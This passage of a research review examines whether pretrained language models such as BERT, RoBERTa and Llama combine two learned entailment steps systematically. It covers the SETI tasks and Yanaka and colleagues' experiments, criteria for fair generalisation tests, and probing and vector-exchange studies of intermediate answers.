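Fu and Frank also trained RoBERTa on the two kinds of step in sequence. When it was trained on the verbs first and the SICK pairs second, it forgot part of what it had learned about the verbs. It got both primitives right only 76.31% of the time, and its accuracy on unseen composites fell to 39.40%. Fu and Frank then tried methods that reused 100 stored examples from the earlier training. The best of these raised accuracy on the primitives to about 94%, but on the composites only to about 45%. Forgetting explained the extra loss from training in sequence, but not the original difficulty with combining the steps.

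The three-label rules are harder than SETI's because negative verbs swap two of the labels. The design may also matter. RoBERTa had one output layer for composites and separate ones for the two primitives, so its answers about primitives didn't feed into its answers about composites. SETI uses the same two labels for primitives and composites, which may help a model apply what it learned from the single steps. Fu and Frank didn't test this factor separately, so the contrast between RoBERTa's two results remains unexplained.

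### What did a few composite examples change?

Fu and Frank next tested how many composites a model needs to see before it improves. They took a harder setting from each of the three tasks and added 0 to 128 composites of the tested kinds to the training data, keeping these examples out of the test. They trained each model for three epochs, or passes through the data.

Most models needed about as many composite examples as there were rows missing from training. In Task 1, where all four rows are missing, their accuracy rose sharply after four composites. In Task 2, where two rows are missing, most improved drastically after two. In Task 3, where one row is missing, one composite was enough for most models. BERT needed more composites than there were missing rows.

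Fu and Frank think the number of examples (four, two and one) matches the number of missing rules, and they conclude that a model can quickly acquire a missing piece of knowledge from one example of it. The match is striking, and it shows that these models don't need thousands of composites to do well on such tests. But one example can fit several rules. "Someone realises that a woman is smiling" doesn't entail "A man is smiling", but this could be because men differ from women, because "realise" isn't veridical, or because both steps must hold. A model that goes from this one case to hundreds of other SICK pairs and 14 other verbs must already have had most of what it needed. The example may only have indicated which of several available ways of answering was right.

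The tests also don't rule out a simpler explanation, that one or two new examples led a model to answer "not entailed" to every composite. Every test item in the Task 2 setting has that answer, and so does every item in Task 3, whichever variant Fu and Frank used (presumably the SICK one, since the verb variant already stood at 100%). A model that did this would score 100% without having learned anything about how the steps combine. It would now mislabel the composites in row 1, which it had labelled correctly before, but the test contains none of those.

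Task 1 is more informative because its test includes both answers. A model that rejected every composite would score about 75%, so a score well above that would mean it had learned to distinguish the rows. For the other two tasks, a second test on the rows from the original training data would show whether the models had kept their earlier ability. If accuracy stayed high on those rows and rose on the missing ones, a general shift towards "not entailed" couldn't explain the improvement.

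A model could get all four rows right by learning four separate associations. For example, it could learn to label a veridical verb with a failing SICK step "not entailed" without learning the general principle that both steps must hold. In the few-shot experiment, the models saw an example of every tested row before they improved, so their success resembles success in the easier settings. They generalised usefully by applying a demonstrated combination to new verbs and sentences, but they didn't work out an undemonstrated row from the others.

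### Size and type of model

Size doesn't explain which models did well. GPT-2 has about 45 times as many parameters as ALBERT, one of the two models that nearly solved Task 1.

| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | Layers | Main pretraining task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | Encoder-only | 17 | 24 | Missing words, sentence order |
| BERT | Encoder-only | 340 | 24 | Missing words, next sentence |
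| RoBERTa | Encoder-only | 355 | 24 | Missing words |
| BART | Encoder-decoder | 406 | 24 | Repairing damaged text |
| T5 | Encoder-decoder | 770 | 24 | Repairing damaged text |
| GPT-2 | Decoder-only | 774 | 36 | Next word |

Parameter counts are a poor measure here, however. ALBERT stores few parameters because its layers share their weights, but it still passes the text through 24 layers, as BERT does. Its success shows that the task doesn't require many separate weights, but a model that does little computation might not do as well.

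Both leading models in Task 1 are encoder-only, so reading the premise and hypothesis in both directions may help. It isn't sufficient, though, because BERT is also encoder-only, and it did substantially worse in Task 1 and needed the most examples in the few-shot experiment. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is more likely to come from pretraining than from architecture. They have the same design and are almost the same size, but RoBERTa had more pretraining text and didn't train on BERT's second task, judging whether one passage followed another in the original document. BERT's weakness may also be particular to SETI, since a similar test of chained inferences gave the opposite result.

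ALBERT also dropped BERT's next-passage task, replacing it with one in which the model judges whether two passages are in the right order. BART, T5 and GPT-2 never trained on the next-passage task either, and they also fell well behind in Task 1, so the task may not explain why BERT did worse than its two relatives that dropped it.

Each of the other comparisons involves several differences at once. GPT-2 is the only decoder-only model, but it also has the most layers, the most parameters and its own pretraining text, any of which could explain why it does worse than RoBERTa, if it does. T5's pretraining included labelled tasks, unlike that of the other five, as well as repairing text, so its results may not be due to its encoder-decoder design alone. Fu and Frank also used the same batch size for all six models and default settings otherwise, which may have suited some models better than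 others.

Fine-tuning each model five times with different random seeds shows how much its score depends on chance during fine-tuning, but every run of a model starts from the same pretrained weights. For a comparison of architectures, the 30 runs in each setting therefore amount to six cases: three encoder-only, two encoder-decoder and one decoder-only. Isolating the effect of architecture would require pretraining several models of each type on the same text, with the same amount of computation and as similar a training task as the designs allow. Without such a comparison, GPT-2's results are weak evidence about decoder-only models in general, and weaker still about the far larger ones of 2026.

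## Is it fair to test a rule of combination that the training data never showed?

Fu and Frank took the scores of about 50% on the harder version of SETI's Task 2 as a sign that the models lack systematicity. But in that version's training data, the verb step and the SICK step always either both hold or both fail. The training examples don't show what to answer when only one step holds, as in every test item, and several rules fit the training data equally well.

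### Counting the rules that fit

A rule of combination gives a yes-or-no answer in each of the four rows, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Each row that appears in training halves the number that still fit. The harder version of Task 2 includes two rows in training, which leaves four rules. The correct answer in both test rows is "not entailed". The scores below are based on the assumption that the two rows appear equally often in the test.

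| Rule | "Realises", SICK step fails (row 2) | "Hopes", SICK step holds (row 3) | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps must hold (AND) | Not entailed | Not entailed | 100% |
| One step is enough (OR) | Entailed | Entailed | 0% |
| Follow the verb | Entailed | Not entailed | 50% |
| Follow the SICK step | Not entailed | Entailed | 50% |

The models' score of 50% fits either one-step rule. Following the verb is probably more likely, because a model has to sort only 30 verbs into two classes, whereas the SICK pairs differ in many ways. A preference for simple rules wouldn't have helped the models, since AND requires attention to both steps and the one-step rules require attention to only one.

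The count also helps explain why most models needed about one few-shot example for each missing row. An example from row 2 rules out OR and "follow the verb". An example from row 3 then rules out "follow the SICK step", so only AND remains.

In the SICK variant of Task 3, the training composites all come from row 1, so eight rules fit the training data. The test contains only row 2, where only four of those rules give the right answer. A model that applies one rule consistently will therefore score either 100% or 0%.

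In this variant, every composite in the training data is an entailment and no separate SICK pair is. A model can therefore label all its training examples correctly by checking either whether they begin with "Someone" and a verb or whether the second sentence follows from the scene in the first. The two methods give different answers only in the test, and the models' poor scores there suggest that they relied largely on the opening words.

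Eight rules also fit the composites in the verb variant, and again half of them give the right answer in the test. Yet the models scored 100%, because "hope" had always been paired with "not entailed". The training composites narrowed down the rule equally in both variants, so the difference in scores reflects which of the possible answers the models favoured.

### What makes a test fair?

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues argued in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019) that a model's failure is hard to interpret unless the training data were sufficient for the task, because the failure may otherwise be due to "a data limitation that no model could overcome".

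They call a training set fair if a very simple learner can solve the whole task after seeing it. This learner is told in advance which parts of a problem combine with which. For each place where parts combine, it keeps a table of the inputs it has seen and their outputs, and it has no output for an input missing from the table. The training data therefore need to include every input that each operation can receive.

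Their example comes from propositional logic. It uses "if … then" (⇒), negation (¬) and a dummy operator (ε) that leaves a truth value unchanged. The sentences have a truth value on the left of the arrow and an operator with a truth value on the right, so there are eight of them. Four are enough for training:

| Training sentence | Value on the right after applying ¬ or ε | Pair that ⇒ receives |
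|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | F | T, F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T | T, T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F | F, F |
| F ⇒ εT | T | F, T |

The arrow receives all four possible pairs of truth values, and each of the other operators receives both truth values. The learner can now evaluate a new sentence such as T ⇒ ¬T by looking up ¬T, which is F, and then what the arrow does with T and F. The tester has held out half the sentences, but the training data still covers every part of each rule.

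The harder version of Task 2 fails this standard because the operation that combines the two steps receives only two of its four possible pairs in training. It also falls outside Fu and Liu's 2026 definition of compositional generalisation, which requires every composition rule in the test to have occurred in training. Geiger and colleagues made the same complaint about some earlier work. In one study, networks had to apply De Morgan's laws for quantifiers, by which "not every dog barks" means the same as "some dog does not bark", without having seen any such equivalences in training.

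A fair test can still be very hard. Geiger and colleagues built one from artificial sentences with quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs, and confirmed that their simple learner solved it perfectly. They then trained six neural networks on 500,000 examples. An LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, got 98% of its training examples right but only 53% of the test, which had three equally common labels. The best network scored 90%, but its designers had built it to match up the phrases of the premise and hypothesis. None of the six was a pretrained transformer, so these scores have little bearing on BERT or T5. But because the training data were sufficient, Geiger and colleagues could attribute the failures to the networks, which nobody can do with the 50% on Task 2.

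But their standard is very demanding. The simple learner needs the correct answer at every intermediate step, so Geiger and colleagues also trained the networks on labels for the smaller phrases. Without those labels, every network failed the hardest version, which they also count as unfair.

By this measure, even the easier version of Task 2 is unfair, because its training data includes all four rows but never labels an individual step. Active-passive pairs appear in training only after non-veridical verbs such as "hope", so the label is always "not entailed", whether or not the passive sentence follows from the active one. A model couldn't learn from those labels that "The detective follows a man" entails "A man is being followed by the detective". Yet the models did about as well on active-passive pairs after veridical verbs as on the control. They had almost certainly learned how passives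 work in pretraining, whereas Geiger and colleagues' simple learner has no pretraining.

### Can pretraining supply the missing rule?

Someone who knows English needs no training on SETI to see that "Someone realises that a woman is smiling" doesn't entail "A man is smiling". A pretrained model has also been trained on a great deal of English, so one can argue that it should have learned the missing rule before fine-tuning. On this view, gaps in the fine-tuning data don't excuse a failure.

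Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from COGS, a test in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas. In its training data, phrases such as "on the table" can describe the object of a sentence ("Emma ate the cake on the table") but never the subject ("The cake on the table burned"). The test includes such subjects. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, consider this unfair because the training data are compatible with a language in which such subjects are ungrammatical. Real languages have similar restrictions. English speakers say both "the cat is sleepy" and "the sleepy cat", but they say "the cat is asleep" and not "the asleep cat", so a learner who assumed that every adjective could appear in both positions would be wrong.

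In a revised version of COGS, a transformer without pretraining scored 0% on these sentences, and a pretrained T5 scored 76% after fine-tuning. T5 had presumably read many sentences with such subjects, but the formulas were new to it, since it came out a year before COGS. When Jabbar and colleagues gave a model without pretraining some examples of subjects containing "beside", while still withholding "in" and "on", its accuracy rose from 4% to 87%. The original failure therefore seems to have come from a lack of evidence, which pretraining or a few examples could supply.

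Pretraining doesn't always have this effect. In *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, Yao and Koller (2022) fine-tuned BART and T5 on the original COGS and found that new structures were still hard for them. The two versions of COGS write their formulas differently, so the benefit may depend on the form of the output. Success after pretraining is also harder to interpret, because pretraining may already have exposed the model to what the experimenter meant to hold out, as Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) warn in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*.

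A model can sometimes handle a combination missing from its training data without any pretraining. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, trained transformers from scratch on a version of COGS with more varied noun phrases, including ones with adjectives and relative clauses. They still kept phrases such as "on the table" out of the subject position. Accuracy on the withheld subjects rose from about 2% to over 90%, while adding more sentences of the old kinds made essentially no difference. The more varied data showed many kinds of noun phrase as both subjects and objects, which was good evidence that the remaining kind should be treated in the same way.

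This result counts against using Geiger and colleagues' condition as a minimum requirement. Moisio and colleagues point out that the 2019 paper defines the condition as sufficient for fairness but also calls it minimal. They accept that it is sufficient but think it is too strict to be necessary, since people readily understand sentences whose subjects have a structure that is new to them.

Experiments with people don't settle whether such a test is fair. In a 2024 study that Jabbar and colleagues discuss, Najoung Kim and Paul Smolensky taught adults a small invented language in which adjectives described only grammatical objects. The adults then used adjectives with subjects more often than chance would predict. Jabbar and colleagues reply that adults already know a language, so they should be compared with a pretrained model.

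A reasonable standard between these positions is that training data don't have to include every case, but something in the data or in the learner's earlier experience has to favour the intended answer. The fine-tuning data in the harder version of Task 2 don't favour AND over the other three rules, so any preference for AND would have to come from pretraining. The success of ALBERT and RoBERTa in Task 1, where all 16 rules fit, suggests that pretraining can supply such a preference, but their failure in Task 2 shows that it doesn't do so reliably.

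### Withholding one rule out of nine

In their 2024 three-label study, Fu and Frank withheld only one of the nine rows at a time from RoBERTa. This leaves far fewer possible tables, because only three fit the other eight rows, one for each possible answer in the missing row. A learner might also guess the missing answer from the pattern in the remaining rows.

Fu and Frank used 21 verbs that take an infinitive: eight positive (such as "manage"), eight neutral (such as "hope") and five negative (such as "fail"). They combined each verb with each of 2,130 SICK pairs to make 44,730 composites. They ran the whole procedure with three random seeds.

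| Verb | SICK pair | Correct answer for the composite | Accuracy when withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Entailment | Entailment | 19.5% |
| Positive | Neutral | Neutral | 73.9% |
| Positive | Contradiction | Contradiction | 13.9% |
| Neutral | Entailment | Neutral | 100% |
| Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | 100% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | Neutral | 57.2% |
| Negative | Entailment | Contradiction | 14.0% |
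| Negative | Neutral | Neutral | 26.5% |
| Negative | Contradiction | Entailment | 15.0% |

RoBERTa's average accuracy of 46.67% combines about 72% on the five rows where the answer is "neutral" with about 16% on the other four. Random guessing among three labels would give 33%, so RoBERTa was consistently choosing wrong answers on those four rows.

The training data may have led RoBERTa to do so. When the first row is missing, composites with positive verbs are always neutral or contradictions, and so are composites with entailing SICK pairs. The training data therefore has no example labelled "entailment" that contains either half of the new composite. Likewise, removing any of the other three rows where RoBERTa did worst removes every example that links either half to the correct label. In the five neutral rows, by contrast, at least one half appears only with the label "neutral" in the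 remaining examples. A model that chose labels by how often they had accompanied each half would do well on the neutral rows and badly on the rest. This doesn't fully explain the results, since RoBERTa got only 26.5% on negative verbs with neutral pairs.

Geiger and colleagues' simple learner would fail here too, because one entry in its table is missing. But a person could probably complete the pattern. "Manages to" preserves neutrality and contradiction, so it presumably preserves entailment too. The missing case is also ordinary English, as in "if a man manages to catch his dog, he catches his pet". The other rows and pretraining both favour the right answer, so the 19.5% is stronger evidence of a weakness than the 50% on Task 2.

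RoBERTa's separate output layer for composites may have made the model look worse than it was. With the first row withheld, the only composites labelled "entailment" combined a negative verb with a contradiction. The layer could easily have learned to output "entailment" only for sentences with words like "fails" and "refuses". RoBERTa might then have correctly inferred that the man catches his pet and still have given the wrong label.

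Errors on the primitives explain very little of the failure. RoBERTa got both primitives in a test composite right about 98% of the time, slightly more often than it did with unfamiliar primitives. On just over half of all the test composites, it got both primitives right but the combination wrong.

People made a different kind of mistake. Fu and Frank asked two trained annotators to label 200 examples, and their answers matched the intended labels more than 90% of the time. When their label for a composite differed from the intended one, it was nearly always because they disagreed with the label for one of its primitives. The annotators were specialists in computational linguistics and had practised with feedback, so they don't represent ordinary speakers. But their answers suggest that the composites are not especially confusing to someone who accepts the primitive labels.

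### Learning the steps at different times

Fu and Frank trained RoBERTa on the two kinds of step in sequence, in two stages of 3,200 examples each, and tried both orders. Training a network this way often overwrites what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

| Training | Both primitives right | Withheld composites right |
|---|---|---|
| Everything mixed together | 94.36% | 46.67% |
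| Verbs, then SICK pairs | 76.31% | 39.40% |
| SICK pairs, then verbs | 70.73% | 37.36% |
| Verbs, then SICK pairs, with replay | 94.04% | 44.89% |
| SICK pairs, then verbs, with replay | 87.43% | 42.34% |

Replay, which mixes the 100 stored examples into the second stage, almost eliminated the forgetting of verbs and reduced the forgetting of SICK pairs by about two-thirds. Fu and Frank tried two other ways of using the stored examples. One limited weight changes that would undo earlier learning, and the other trained the model to keep giving its earlier outputs. Both left accuracy on the composites at about 42%, whichever primitive the model learned first.

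Fu and Frank attribute the lower scores to the model forgetting the primitives. But each stage also had its own composites, drawn from different rows of the table, so the model may have forgotten some composition rules as well.

Verbs were easier to learn than SICK pairs, and starting with them gave better results. To test whether composites would also benefit from an easy-first order, Fu and Frank added a third stage that presented them by verb class, in order of the accuracy in the nine-row table, with neutral verbs first, then positive, then negative. This produced 48.22% on the withheld rows, compared with 46.06% for the reverse order. A model that received the same additional data in random order, and whose earlier training had also been mixed, reached 48.64%. A good order therefore reduced the harm from learning in stages but had no advantage over mixing everything. The neutral verbs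 may also have been the "easy" class because their answer never changes.

### Invented words and a larger model

Fu and Frank tested how much RoBERTa relied on words it already knew by replacing important words with invented ones, such as "manage" with "blicke" and "dog" with "ozf". They replaced the verbs and 438 pairs of related words. This changed 813 SICK pairs, but they kept all the labels. RoBERTa had to learn from fine-tuning alone that "blicke" was a positive verb.

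Without familiar words, RoBERTa's accuracy on withheld composites fell from 46.15% to 39.34%, and its accuracy on pairs of primitives fell from 92.92% to 81.37%. Fu and Frank conclude that exposure during pretraining doesn't account for their main findings. Accuracy on composites was about half of accuracy on primitives in both conditions, so familiar words seem to have helped RoBERTa mainly with the single steps. But the surrounding grammar was still English, so the experiment removed only part of what pretraining could contribute to combining those steps.

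Fu and Frank also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model about 20 times the size of RoBERTa-large, using a method that trains a small set of added weights. It got both primitives right 95.17% of the time and the withheld composites right 49.51% of the time, less than three points better than RoBERTa on ordinary English. Training in stages lowered its score on composites to 44.39% with verbs first and 42.63% with SICK pairs first. Llama had more pretraining, but its fine-tuning data was missing the same row of the table. They report no results for Llama without fine-tuning, which might have shown whether it could already judge these composites.

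## Do models combine two learned inferences, or match new cases to old ones?

A model can label a composite inference correctly either by working out both steps and combining the answers or by repeating the label of training examples that look similar. An overall score often can't distinguish the two. Fu and Frank published only overall scores for SETI's Task 1, which ALBERT and RoBERTa nearly solved. Yanaka and colleagues scored each kind of composite separately in an earlier experiment with much the same design.

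### Three successes and one failure

Yanaka and colleagues built two datasets from the same 30 verbs. The naturalistic one combines the verbs with 1,000 SICK pairs, which gives 30,000 verb inferences and 30,000 composite inferences. The synthetic one has 6,000 of each and replaces the SICK pairs with 3,000 inferences about "and", "or" and "not". In one of its composites, "Someone noticed that Henry and Daniel found Elliot, John and Fred" entails "Henry found John". A theorem prover labelled the logical step, so those labels don't depend on anyone's intuitions.

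They trained an LSTM and BERT-base, which has half as many layers as the BERT in SETI, on the primitives alone. BERT learned the single steps well. On new examples, it scored 99.2% on the verb step in both datasets, 100% on the logical step and 89.1% on the SICK step. The table gives accuracy on the composites, averaged over five runs. Its last column gives human judgements of the naturalistic composites.

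| Verb step | Embedded step | Correct answer | LSTM, synthetic | LSTM, naturalistic | BERT, synthetic | BERT, naturalistic | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Entailed | 89.0% | 97.1% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Holds | Fails | Not entailed | 6.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 8.9% | 98.8% |
| Fails | Holds | Not entailed | 93.4% | 97.1% | 99.4% | 100% | 44.9% |
| Fails | Fails | Not entailed | 92.1% | 97.3% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.6% |
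| Overall | | | 70.2% | 72.9% | 75.7% | 77.2% | 85.5% |

BERT was almost perfect on three kinds of composite and almost always wrong on the fourth, where the verb is veridical but the embedded sentence doesn't entail the hypothesis. Some of these pairs share hardly any words, such as "Someone remembered that a cat was playing with a device" and "The boy was enthusiastically playing in the mud". If BERT had relied on word overlap, it would have correctly rejected a pair like this, so overlap can't explain the failure. Its predictions seem to have depended on the verb and not on the hypothesis.

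BERT's overall scores of 75.7% and 77.2% obscure this pattern. Half of the verbs are veridical and half of the embedded steps hold, so the four groups are about the same size. A model that uses only the verb gets three groups right and one wrong, so its overall score is (100 + 0 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 75%, barely lower than BERT's. BERT's high scores in three groups are no evidence that it can chain two steps, because the verb alone gives the right answer in those groups.

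The sentences themselves weren't too hard, since BERT scored 100% in every group when Yanaka and colleagues trained it on a random 90% of the composites and tested it on the rest. The failure also didn't depend on the repetitive "Someone" sentences. With 40 other openings, such as "Some economists" or "At that moment, we", accuracy on the difficult group fell further, to 2.3%. Yanaka and colleagues also reversed the labels of 10% of the verb inferences to imitate how context can affect what a verb implies. BERT then scored 17.9% on the difficult group and about 94% to 96% on the others.

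General training in inference helped less than it first appeared to. Yanaka and colleagues added MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset covering many kinds of text, to the primitives. BERT's score on the difficult group rose from 0.4% to 60.5% on the synthetic data, but only from 8.9% to 22.3% on the naturalistic data. They found that the models tended to answer "not entailed" whenever one of the sentences contained a negation. Negation words often signal a contradiction in MultiNLI, and the same cue gives the right answer for synthetic pairs such as "Someone knew that Fred praised Henry or Ann" and "Fred did not praise Ann". So even a single group's score can rise without any improvement in chaining.

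### Did a few composites teach BERT to chain?

Yanaka and colleagues then added composites to the training data, one veridical verb at a time. BERT scored 100% on the whole naturalistic test after four verbs, while the LSTM needed twelve. When the team repeated the experiment without the SICK primitives, accuracy still improved. A model that combined the verb step with the SICK step should have done worse without one of them, so the team concluded that the models were classifying composites by their similarity to training examples.

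The missing primitives are weaker evidence than they seem, because the added composites contain the same information. After a veridical verb, a composite always has the same label as the SICK pair inside it. If "Someone knows that a woman is smiling" doesn't entail "A man is smiling", then "A woman is smiling" doesn't entail it either. A model that combined steps could therefore have learned the SICK step from these composites and still scored 100%.

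Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define matching more exactly in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. They call two fragments of input functionally equivalent if the fragments shared at least *k* contexts in training and exchanging them never changed the output. The coverage of a training set is every input a learner can reach from the training examples by exchanging equivalent fragments. A learner can find the right answer by substitution alone for inputs inside the coverage, but needs some other way of generalising for inputs outside it.

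Substitution can explain BERT's results. In the verb primitives, "know" and "realise" always lead to the same answer when followed by the same clause. Once a model has learned that "Someone knows that a woman is smiling" doesn't entail "A man is smiling", it can replace "knows" with "realises" and keep the label, without working out whether "A woman is smiling" entails "A man is smiling". All the composites come from the same 1,000 SICK pairs, so training on those for a few verbs may give the model a starting point for most of the test. BERT scored 8.9% before Yanaka and colleagues added those composites to the training data, which until then had no examples to substitute from.

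Without the verb primitives, nothing in the fine-tuning data distinguishes "hope" from "know", so the same account predicts that a model will treat "Someone hopes that a boy is playing a guitar" as if it were "A boy is playing a guitar". Yanaka and colleagues found that both models made this error without the primitives, failing when a non-veridical verb such as "hope" came before an embedded step that held.

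These results don't prove that BERT was merely exchanging verbs after it saw the extra composites, since a model that had just learned to chain the two steps would also have scored 100%. The evidence for matching is strongest before BERT saw those composites, when it had learned both steps but consistently used only one.

Substitution explains less of the models' performance on SETI. All six models handled the easier version of Task 2 well, although in training no SICK pair appears with both kinds of verb, and no verb appears with both word substitutions and active-passive changes. There is therefore no obvious way to turn the training composites into the test cases by swapping fragments. The models must have drawn on pretraining or learned something more general than which fragments are interchangeable.

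### People make the opposite mistake

Three crowdworkers rated each of Yanaka and colleagues' 960 composites from 1 (definitely not true) to 5 (definitely true), and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as "entailed". The crowdworkers' majority answer almost always matched the official label in the group where BERT failed, so BERT's errors there can't be due to disputed labels.

Crowdworkers accepted more than half of the composites in which a non-veridical verb introduced a clause that entailed the hypothesis, while BERT had no trouble with these items. Someone who ignored the verb and judged only whether the clause entailed the hypothesis would get all of these items wrong and every other item right. The crowdworkers' answers fall between that pattern and the official labels, which means people often went by the content of the clause, while BERT went by the verb.

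How often they did so depended on the verb. Yanaka and colleagues also collected judgements on the verb step alone, for example whether "Someone believed that a man is jumping off a low wall" entails that he is jumping. The answers matched the official label "not entailed" for 91% of the items with "doubt" and 77% of those with "hope" or "wish", but for 19% of those with "believe" and 14% of those with "hear". Yet in an earlier dataset that used the bare sentence "Someone believed that something happened", 90% of judges treated "believe" as non-veridical. The added detail seems to make people judge the clause as a description of a real scene, even though the sentence says only that someone believed it.

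Training doesn't entirely remove this tendency. The two trained annotators in Fu and Frank's three-label study made a total of 15 errors on the verb step, and about 13 were of this kind.

BERT scored perfectly on this group because its training data labelled every inference from "believe" and "hear" as "not entailed", and it learned that convention. The crowdworkers had no such training, so the score doesn't show that BERT reasons better than people. If the majority judgement replaced the official label, BERT's overall score on the naturalistic composites would fall from 77.2% to about 63%. Comparing its 77.2% with people's 85.5% is also misleading, because the totals are fairly close but the errors are in different groups, and only BERT's are clearly errors of inference.

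### Why did ALBERT and RoBERTa do better?

In SETI's Task 1, ALBERT and RoBERTa scored too high to have relied on the verb alone. The two studies differ in several ways that might explain the contrast with BERT.

One possible explanation is the amount of training on each step. Yanaka and colleagues' naturalistic data has 30 verb inferences for every SICK pair, whereas Fu and Frank balanced the two. A model trained on so many examples of "Someone realises that ..." might well learn to rely only on the verb. But in the synthetic data the ratio is only two to one, and BERT did even worse on the difficult group, so the imbalance can't be the whole explanation.

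The amount and kind of data also differ. Yanaka and colleagues trained for up to 25 passes through about 28,000 naturalistic examples, while SETI's easier Task 1 has 3,366 examples. Prolonged training on sentences where the verb always decides the answer could strengthen a model's tendency to rely on the verb. SETI's Task 1 also uses only word substitutions, such as "boy" to "kid", which may be easier to learn than the mixture in the earlier study. Neither study tested either explanation.

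Differences between the models are a more plausible explanation, because SETI's six models had the same data and scoring and still varied widely. BERT-large's weak result in SETI is consistent with BERT-base's failure in the earlier study. Depth might contribute to the contrast between the studies, since BERT-base has only 12 layers, but BERT-large has 24, as many as ALBERT and RoBERTa, and still did poorly. Pretraining is the most likely source, although neither study isolates which part of it would matter.

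Scoring can't explain why ALBERT and RoBERTa succeeded, but it may hide how the other four models failed. If they followed the verb, their results would look like BERT's in the earlier study, with three groups right and one wrong. Separate scores for SETI's four rows would show whether they did. Running RoBERTa-large on Yanaka and colleagues' data would show whether its success depends on SETI's mixture of examples.

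### Looking for an intermediate answer inside BERT

Even a perfect score in all four groups wouldn't show that a model works out whether the embedded step holds before answering. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, looked inside BERT-base for such an intermediate answer. They used a simpler combination, in which a relation between two words interacts with negation. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", because flowers are plants. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the entailment.

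Their dataset has 2,678 sentence pairs of this kind, 1,202 of them with "not". They first trained BERT on SNLI, a large NLI dataset based on image captions. It scored 94.4% on the pairs without negation and 2.2% on those with it. As in Yanaka and colleagues' experiment, a score so far below chance means BERT consistently applied the wrong rule, here by treating negated sentences as if the "not" were absent. SNLI has only 38 examples with negation in both sentences. MultiNLI has about 18,000, but adding it to the training data made almost no difference.

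Next they fine-tuned BERT on some of the negated pairs and tested it on pairs with different nouns. For example, they might train it on pairs about trees and instruments, then test it on pairs about dogs and buildings. BERT scored 90.0% on the new nouns and still got 90.5% on SNLI. It couldn't have memorised the answers for particular pairs of words, and it hadn't simply learned to reverse every answer. Without pretraining, BERT reached only 62.3%, so much of its information about the words must have come from pretraining.

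A model can solve the task in two steps. It can find which of the two words is more general, then reverse the answer if the sentences contain "not". If BERT works this way, one of its internal vectors should encode the relation between the words before any reversal. Geiger and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read this relation from 36 of BERT's vectors, three in each layer. The probes succeeded at nearly every location, but a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

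To test whether BERT uses the information, they exchanged vectors between examples:

1. Run BERT on one example and record the vector at a chosen location.
2. Run it on a second example, but replace the vector at that location with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the final answer changes as the two-step procedure predicts.

Suppose the second example has the premise "not trees" and the hypothesis "not elms", which is an entailment because elms are trees. The recorded vector comes from an example that goes from "pugs" to "dogs", the more general word. If the vector encodes the relation between the two words and BERT relies on it, the answer should change to "not entailed", even though the words in the second example haven't changed. If the relation runs in the same direction in both examples, the answer should stay the same.

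Geiger and colleagues made about seven million exchanges at the most promising location, the third-layer vector for the changed word in the hypothesis. They then looked for groups of examples in which every exchange had the predicted result, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37, together about 9% of the dataset. If the exchanges had affected the answers at random, even one group of more than 20 would have been extremely unlikely.

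These results rule out chance, but they don't show that BERT follows the two-step procedure in general. Geiger and colleagues searched for groups that fitted the procedure, and the largest covers only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in the dataset. However, they ran the full set of exchanges at only one location, and BERT may store the relation elsewhere for other words. Their conclusion that BERT "partially embeds" the procedure seems fair.

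So BERT-base, the model that ignored the embedded step in Yanaka and colleagues' test, can form an intermediate result and use it in at least some cases. Its training was more helpful here, because Geiger and colleagues' fine-tuning data showed how negation affects the relation between words, whereas Yanaka and colleagues' primitives never contained a verb and a SICK pair together. Neither Yanaka and colleagues nor Fu and Frank swapped internal vectors in this way, so it is unknown whether RoBERTa solves SETI's Task 1 by working out the embedded step.

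### Two routes to the same answer

Later studies of larger models often use factual questions with two steps, or hops. If *f* gives the author of a book and *g* gives a person's year of birth, then *g*(*f*(*x*)) is the birth year of book *x*'s author. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested 18 such combinations, including arithmetic and translation as well as facts. They counted how often a model failed on the combination although it could do each hop separately. On a subset of four tasks, this happened in 72% of cases for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, and 39% for the largest, with 405 billion.

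Those figures partly reflect the prompts, which gave ten worked examples without naming the task, so the models also had to infer what to combine. With explicit instructions, failures fell more steeply as the models grew. The figures are also for models from 2024 and 2025. Still, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, cite this work among their evidence that language models remain unreliable at compositional generalisation. Their approach uses a program outside the network to do much of the combining.

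Khandelwal and Pavlick were mainly interested in what happens inside a model when it succeeds. They used the logit lens, which decodes a vector from an intermediate layer as if it were the final one, to see which words it would make most likely. If a model finds the opposite of a word and then translates that opposite into Spanish, the English opposite should become prominent in the middle layers before the Spanish answer does.

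In Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, the intermediate answer became detectable when the task was to give a word's opposite in Spanish. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never became detectable, even though the answers were correct. In 82% of individual cases, the intermediate answer was either prominent or almost absent. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first route compositional and the second direct. Which route the model used was only weakly related to accuracy, and the intermediate answer often appeared in cases the model got wrong as well.

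The direct route was more common when a single fixed shift could bring the model's input vectors close to the vectors for the answers. This relationship explained about 65% of the variation between tasks. If pretraining has arranged films and birth years this way, the model may not need to find the director. The combination then works more like a single learned association, such as an entry in Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book, than like a rule applied to parts.

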